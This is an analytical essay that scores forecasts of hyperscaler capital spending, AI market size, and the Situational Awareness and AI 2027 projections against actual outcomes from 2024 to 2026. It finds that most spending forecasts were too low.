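A forecast should be compared with spending by the same companies. CFO Dive (2025) reported that the bank UBS expected the "big four" technology firms to spend as much as $280 billion on capex in 2025. The usual four are Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but the UBS list has Apple in place of Microsoft. Dividing the forecast by the usual four's spending gives about 0.67, but this ratio doesn't measure the forecast's accuracy because the companies differ. The forecast was still too low, because Amazon, Google and Meta alone spent about $298 billion.

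The definition of capex has to match too. *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, from Fitzgerald's blog Platformonomics, puts the usual four companies' 2025 capex at $416 billion. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026), citing Bloomberg's calculations, puts the same total at $359 billion. Fitzgerald includes finance leases, and Microsoft's $29 billion of them would explain about half of the gap. Since forecasters seldom state which definition they use, several scores below are ranges.

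Forecasters should also score the first published projection. Alphabet began 2025 expecting to spend $75 billion and spent $91.5 billion, a score of 0.82. Late in the year it had raised its guidance to $93 billion, according to CIO Dive. Scoring only that last figure would give 1.02 and make Alphabet's forecasting look almost perfect.

Finally, a projection should be scored only after the year it covers is over. Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) reports TrendForce's August estimate that nine cloud companies would spend $886.7 billion on capex in 2026. By October, the estimate was 8% higher. All scores for 2026 below are therefore provisional.

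Some well-known projections fail these rules regardless of the outcome. PwC measured its $15.7 trillion against a simulated world that nobody will observe, and Lee and Greenbaum did not offer their $7.6 trillion as a forecast. Government pledges seldom come with a list of projects to check. In 2024 the research firm Bernstein forecast Big Tech capex of "more than $1 trillion" over five years, according to Business Insider's *Big Tech is going wild on AI spending next year and beyond* (2024). Counting from January 2024, the usual four companies passed that total in under three years. The forecast had no upper limit, so it could only have been wrong if spending had been $1 trillion or less.

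### Capex forecasts

Analysts' capex forecasts are the easiest to score, because companies publish the outcome within weeks of the year's end. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, the consensus implied that hyperscaler capex would grow about 20%, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). Actual growth exceeded 50% in both years. *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* (2025), from the credit research firm CreditSights, puts growth for the five largest companies at 63% in 2024 and about 73% in 2025. Dividing forecast by actual spending gives the consensus a score of 0.74 (1.20 ÷ 1.63) for 2024 and 0.69 for 2025. Comparing growth rates avoids most problems caused by differing definitions, as long as each source uses the same definition in both years.

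Alphabet is a cleaner test because it did not use finance leases. In early 2024, analysts expected it to spend about $36.5 billion that year, according to MediaPost. It spent $52.5 billion, so the forecast was 0.70 of actual spending. For 2025, the consensus was $58.7 billion, according to S&P Global (2025), and the ratio was 0.64. Alphabet's own guidance for 2025 was well above the consensus but still too low.

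Forecasts for the usual four in 2025 had similar errors. S&P Global's *Assessing the Factors Driving Technology Investments* (2025), published that January, gives a consensus of $274 billion, apparently for 2025. In November 2024, Morgan Stanley had forecast about $300 billion, and the companies' own early plans totaled $320 billion, according to Quartz (2025).

Forecasts for 2026 depend heavily on when they were made. Barton's *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, a note from the investment firm Coatue, puts the consensus in late 2025 at about $518 billion, 65% higher than at the start of that year. That implies a starting level of about $314 billion. Goldman Sachs recorded a rise from $465 billion just before companies reported their third-quarter results to $527 billion afterwards.

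In January 2026, a month after Goldman Sachs published the $527 billion figure, *Microsoft and Meta earnings preview* (Otto, 2026) gave a consensus of almost $500 billion. The lower figure does not show that analysts had cut their forecasts, because Otto's group of companies includes Apple and leaves out Oracle, which spends much more than Apple.

The table scores the $465 billion and $527 billion projections against two outcomes because Goldman Sachs does not name the companies in its group. Guidance for the usual four companies was $720–740 billion in October 2026, while the bank's own consensus figure had reached $794 billion by August. The larger figure probably includes Oracle, since Evertiq reports that five North American companies, including Oracle, account for just under $800 billion, or nearly 90% of TrendForce's August total.

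For forecasts that definitely cover five companies, the outcome should be roughly $770–835 billion. The low end is the four companies' guidance plus the $50 billion that Oracle planned to spend in its fiscal year. The high end uses Fitzgerald's wider measure of capex and Oracle's actual spending of $56 billion.

| Forecast | Made | Amount | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **For 2025** | | | | |
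| Morgan Stanley, four companies | November 2024 | $300 billion | $359–416 billion | 0.72–0.84 |
| Consensus, four companies | January 2025 | $274 billion | $359–416 billion | 0.66–0.76 |
| Companies' own plans, four companies | Early 2025 | $320 billion | $359–416 billion | 0.77–0.89 |
| **For 2026** | | | | |
| Morgan Stanley, four companies | November 2024 | $336.5 billion | $720–740 billion | 0.45–0.47 |
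| Consensus, from Barton | January 2025 | About $314 billion | $720–794 billion | 0.40–0.44 |
| Consensus, Goldman Sachs | October 2025 | $465 billion | $720–794 billion | 0.59–0.65 |
| Consensus, Goldman Sachs | Late 2025 | $527 billion | $720–794 billion | 0.66–0.73 |
| CreditSights, five companies | Late 2025 | $602 billion | $770–835 billion | 0.72–0.78 |
| CreditSights, five companies | February 2026 | $750 billion | $770–835 billion | 0.90–0.97 |
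| Epoch AI's trend, five companies | February 2026 | $770 billion | $770–835 billion | 0.92–1.00 |

Every forecast in the table was too low or about right. Those made about two years ahead predicted less than half of the spending. Forecasts were much more accurate by February 2026, but the CreditSights revision relied heavily on the companies' own announcements. Chalfin and Pugh (2026), in *Hyperscaler Capex 2026*, raised the firm's estimate by about a quarter after Alphabet, Amazon and Meta announced budgets far above the consensus. Otto put the consensus for Meta at nearly $110 billion two days before the company's January results, which included guidance with a low end above that figure.

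Epoch AI did about as well without using guidance. Its *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* extended past growth to project $770 billion, which was above both company statements and analysts' projections at the time. Epoch AI forecast $155.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and actual spending was $156.1 billion, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Spending has since exceeded the growth trend. At 72% a year, the five companies would have spent about $203 billion in the third quarter, but four of them alone spent more than $210 billion.

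### How much of the miss was price

Analysts forecast capex in current dollars, and much of the extra spending in 2026 went to higher memory prices. The earlier calculation from TrendForce's figures gave 2026 capex of about $707 billion in 2025 prices, 26% below the $957 billion forecast in current prices. If the same discount applies to the outcomes in the table, they fall from $720–794 billion to about $530–590 billion. The late-2025 consensus of $527 billion would then be 0.90–0.99 of the outcome instead of 0.66–0.73.

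This adjustment is generous to the analysts, who had probably allowed for part of the increase because memory prices were already rising in late 2025. Companies might also have bought more equipment if it had been cheaper. Still, the adjustment suggests that analysts misjudged 2026 prices much more than quantities. A forecaster who raised an estimate of computing power by the full 37–51% that the consensus missed would overestimate how many chips companies bought.

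The adjustment does not explain why the consensus forecasts for 2024 and 2025 were wrong, because the steepest rise in memory prices came later. Analysts seem to have underestimated companies' demand for equipment in those years.

### Market-size forecasts

Forecasts of the AI market are much harder to score, because research firms redefine the market before the forecast year arrives. Gartner's September 2025 edition implied AI spending of about $2.03 trillion in 2026, and its November 2026 edition gives $2.75 trillion. The score would be 0.74, but Gartner added indirect services and other categories between the two editions.

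Scoring growth instead of levels removes much of this problem. The September edition had spending growing 37% in 2026. If Gartner has not changed its restated 2025 total of $1.757 trillion again, the November figure implies growth of 56%. The score is then

1.37 ÷ 1.56 = 0.88

so more than half of the apparent error came from the change of definition. The method works only if a firm restates the starting year under its new definition. Otherwise the old forecast has no matching outcome.

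Forecasts from 2016 to 2022 have the same problem on a larger scale. The largest category in Gartner's September 2025 table, phones with generative AI, did not exist when firms made those forecasts. Nobody can say whether a firm forecasting the 2025 AI market in 2018 meant to include phones bought mainly for their cameras. Comparing the two totals would mostly measure how much the definition of the AI market has widened.

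Forecasts for a narrow product are better candidates for scoring. By mid-2024, Gartner expected AI chip revenue to grow 33% that year. Dean estimated that spending on AI data centers, of which chips are a large part, rose from $110 billion in 2023 to $270 billion in 2024. Gartner also counted chips for phones and PCs, so the two measures can't be compared exactly. But chip revenue is unlikely to have grown only 33% if spending on data centers rose almost 2.5-fold.

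### *Situational Awareness* and AI 2027

In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI could do the work of AI researchers by 2027, and supported this with yearly figures for spending, chips, power and revenue. He put worldwide AI investment at about $150 billion in 2024 and $500 billion in 2026. *AI 2027* relies on Dean's projection of AI data center spending, which is $400 billion in 2025, $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027.

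The outcome for 2026 lies between two estimates. Goldman Sachs's $1 trillion is probably too high because it includes investment beyond data centers. The low estimate, at least $580 billion, uses CreditSights' view that about 75% of the five hyperscalers' 2026 capex pays for AI infrastructure. It must be too low for the world because it leaves out every other company.

| Forecast | Outcome | Score |
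|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, AI investment in 2026: $500 billion | $580 billion to $1 trillion | 0.50–0.86 |
| Dean, AI data center spending in 2026: $600 billion | $580 billion to $1 trillion | 0.60–1.03 |
| Dean, computing power added in 2025: 11 million H100e | About 13 million H100e | 0.85 |
| AI 2027, leading lab's annualized revenue at the end of 2025: $18 billion | About $20 billion | 0.90 |
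| Aschenbrenner, leading company's annualized AI revenue in mid-2026: $100 billion | About $47 billion | 2.1 |

Aschenbrenner's growth rate was more accurate than his spending levels. His essay projected a 3.3-fold rise in spending between 2024 and 2026, while the rise from Dean's $270 billion for 2024 to Goldman Sachs's $1 trillion for 2026 is 3.7-fold. So even against the larger 2026 figure, most of the error came from a starting figure that was too low.

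Dean's path adds up to $780 billion for 2023 to 2025, very close to the total of about $800 billion that Goldman Sachs's figures imply. But Dean wrote in April 2025 and already knew roughly what companies had spent in the first two years, which makes the close match less impressive.

The largest training runs did not keep up with investment. Aschenbrenner's projection starts from GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023), which took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The computing power used for the largest models then grows about 3.2-fold a year, reaching about 9 × 10^26 operations by mid-2026. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, at about 2.5 times the projected level. But in mid-2025 the largest confirmed training systems had 100,000 to 150,000 chips, compared with about 300,000 in the projection. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations,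 at most a ninth of the projected level.

AI 2027 missed by more. Dean forecast that the leading lab would train a model with 4 × 10^27 operations by February 2026, and estimated OpenAI's largest run of 2024 at about 3 × 10^26. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project judged that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. If GPT-4.5's run was the one Dean had estimated, the forecast was about 13 times too high. The group stressed that it was very uncertain because labs disclose so little about training.

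Data center sites have grown closer to schedule than training runs have. Aschenbrenner expected a training cluster to draw about 1 gigawatt in 2026, and OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt Abilene campus was nearly complete in November. The labs had enough computing power for larger runs but seem to have used it for other things. Dean assumed that the leading lab would use 40% of its computing power for training runs, far more than a typical Anthropic run needed in 2026. A forecaster could therefore have predicted total spending correctly and been wrong about the size of the largest training run by a factor of ten.

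### How AI 2027 graded itself

The AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions by speed, with 1 meaning that progress was on schedule and 0.5 meaning that it was half as fast as predicted. Overall, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule and most measures of computing power were on pace, but AI's effect on the speed of software research was behind.

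The overall grade depends on how the group averages the predictions. It first averaged within categories, such as computing power and revenue, which gives a grade between 58% and 66%. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A scenario with more predictions about money and chips would therefore have received a better grade without being better at forecasting what AI can do.

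The group's published graph for coding tasks contained an error. Progress ran at 0.66 of the pace predicted by the published curve, but at 1.04 of the pace predicted by the curve the group's model should have produced. The 1.04 figure is the fairer grade for the model, but 0.66 is fairer for the publication because readers who used the graph to plan had only the published curve.

The 65% result is from early 2026. The group adjusted its dates for expected slowdowns in training compute and hiring, and put the period in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Since then, METR has measured faster progress, and several of the same forecasters have moved their dates earlier. The scenario's next revenue projection is $55 billion annualized for the leading lab by the end of 2026. OpenAI was at about $50 billion in October. Anthropic's third-quarter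 computing bill was 58% of its revenue, which implies revenue of about $68 billion a year, though Anthropic counts sales through partners in full.

### The AI Digest survey

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, asked people to forecast the state of AI a year later. The 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

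| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.53 |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% | 0.76 |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% | 0.83 |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.97 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
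| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% | 1.09 |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 3.2 |

These forecasters expected very fast progress, yet they underestimated revenue almost twofold, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. It listed the three companies' revenue as $4.7 billion, which included an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion.

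The error splits neatly into two parts:

30.4 ÷ 16 = (6.4 ÷ 4.7) × (4.75 ÷ 3.4)

1.9 ≈ 1.36 × 1.40

The median forecast missed partly because its baseline was out of date and partly because it implied 3.4-fold growth, when actual growth was 4.75-fold. With the right baseline and the same 3.4-fold growth, the median would have been about $22 billion. That would have scored 0.72, close to the analysts' scores for capex.

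Epoch AI considered whether people had confused annualized revenue with the year's total, which would be lower, but doubts that this explains much. Of the 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, only two referred to the full year, and the other 22 were vague.

Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The survey therefore gives little reason to trust either group's longer-range dates, and it also covers only one year.

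### Do the errors share a direction?

Nearly all the forecasts of spending and AI company revenue above were too low. The clear exception is Aschenbrenner's $100 billion of revenue for mid-2026, which required revenue to double every six months. Forecasts of what the money would produce were too high for the largest training runs and software repairs, and too low for cybersecurity.

In 2024 and 2025, actual capex was about 1.4 times what the consensus implied at the start of the year. If the forecasts for 2026 are too low by the same ratio, spending will be about $738 billion instead of the $527 billion consensus. That is very close to the four companies' October guidance. Goldman Sachs reached a similar figure in December 2025 by comparing the AI boom with earlier technology booms. It suggested that spending could exceed the estimates by as much as $200 billion, which would make $727 billion.

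But the evidence for a lasting bias is thin. The tables have many rows but cover only three years, and the same few companies' decisions determined the result in nearly every row. If errors were equally likely to go either way, forecasts would miss in the same direction all three years a quarter of the time. The companies' influence on the totals is also growing. S&P Global (2026) reports that analysts expect five hyperscalers to account for 52% of all capex by S&P 500 companies in 2028, up from 13% in 2020. If a few boards changed their spending plans, all the errors could reverse at once.

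Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending falling from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023. If analysts had expected their usual 20% growth for 2023, their forecast would have been 1.24 times actual spending. A forecaster who had also multiplied by 1.4 would have expected $267 billion, or 1.73 times actual spending.

The telecoms boom of the late 1990s ended much worse. Companies built networks for traffic they expected to grow far faster than it did, and after 2000 their spending fell sharply. Anyone who had learned during the boom to raise every estimate would still have been raising them when spending fell. Expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists, had a smaller boom in the 1980s. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987.

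S&P Global describes a cycle in which companies keep investing even as borrowing gets more expensive, overshoot until the next investment no longer earns more than it costs to finance, and then spend less. The size of past booms is a poor guide to when spending will fall. Goldman Sachs calculated that hyperscaler capex would match the telecoms peak, as a share of GDP, at $700 billion in 2026. The companies are passing that level without announcing any cuts.

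Financing is a better warning sign. In December 2025 Goldman Sachs thought supply shortages or investors' appetite would limit capex before companies' cash did. Fitzgerald puts the free cash flow (the cash left after capex) of the usual four at $62 billion for the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Hyperscalers can still borrow, so this drop does not show when the turning point will come. But it means investors' willingness to lend now matters more than it did when the low forecasts were made.

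Forecasts for 2027 will be a better test, because they disagree about whether the boom slows.

| Forecast for 2027 | Amount | Whose spending |
|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | About $1 trillion | Four companies |
| Consensus, Vanguard | About $1.1 trillion | Hyperscalers, not named |
| Analysts' expectation, quoted by Nvidia | $1.3 trillion | Top five hyperscalers |
| Epoch AI's trend, extended at 72% | About $1.3 trillion | Five companies |
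| TrendForce | Over $1.5 trillion | Nine companies |

In Vanguard's series, growth nearly stops after 2027, and spending stays at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year until 2030. Analysts have wrongly predicted a slowdown every year since 2024, but one has to come eventually. If Vanguard's projection is right and covers the same five companies, Epoch AI's trend would score about 1.2 for 2027 and 1.9 for 2028.
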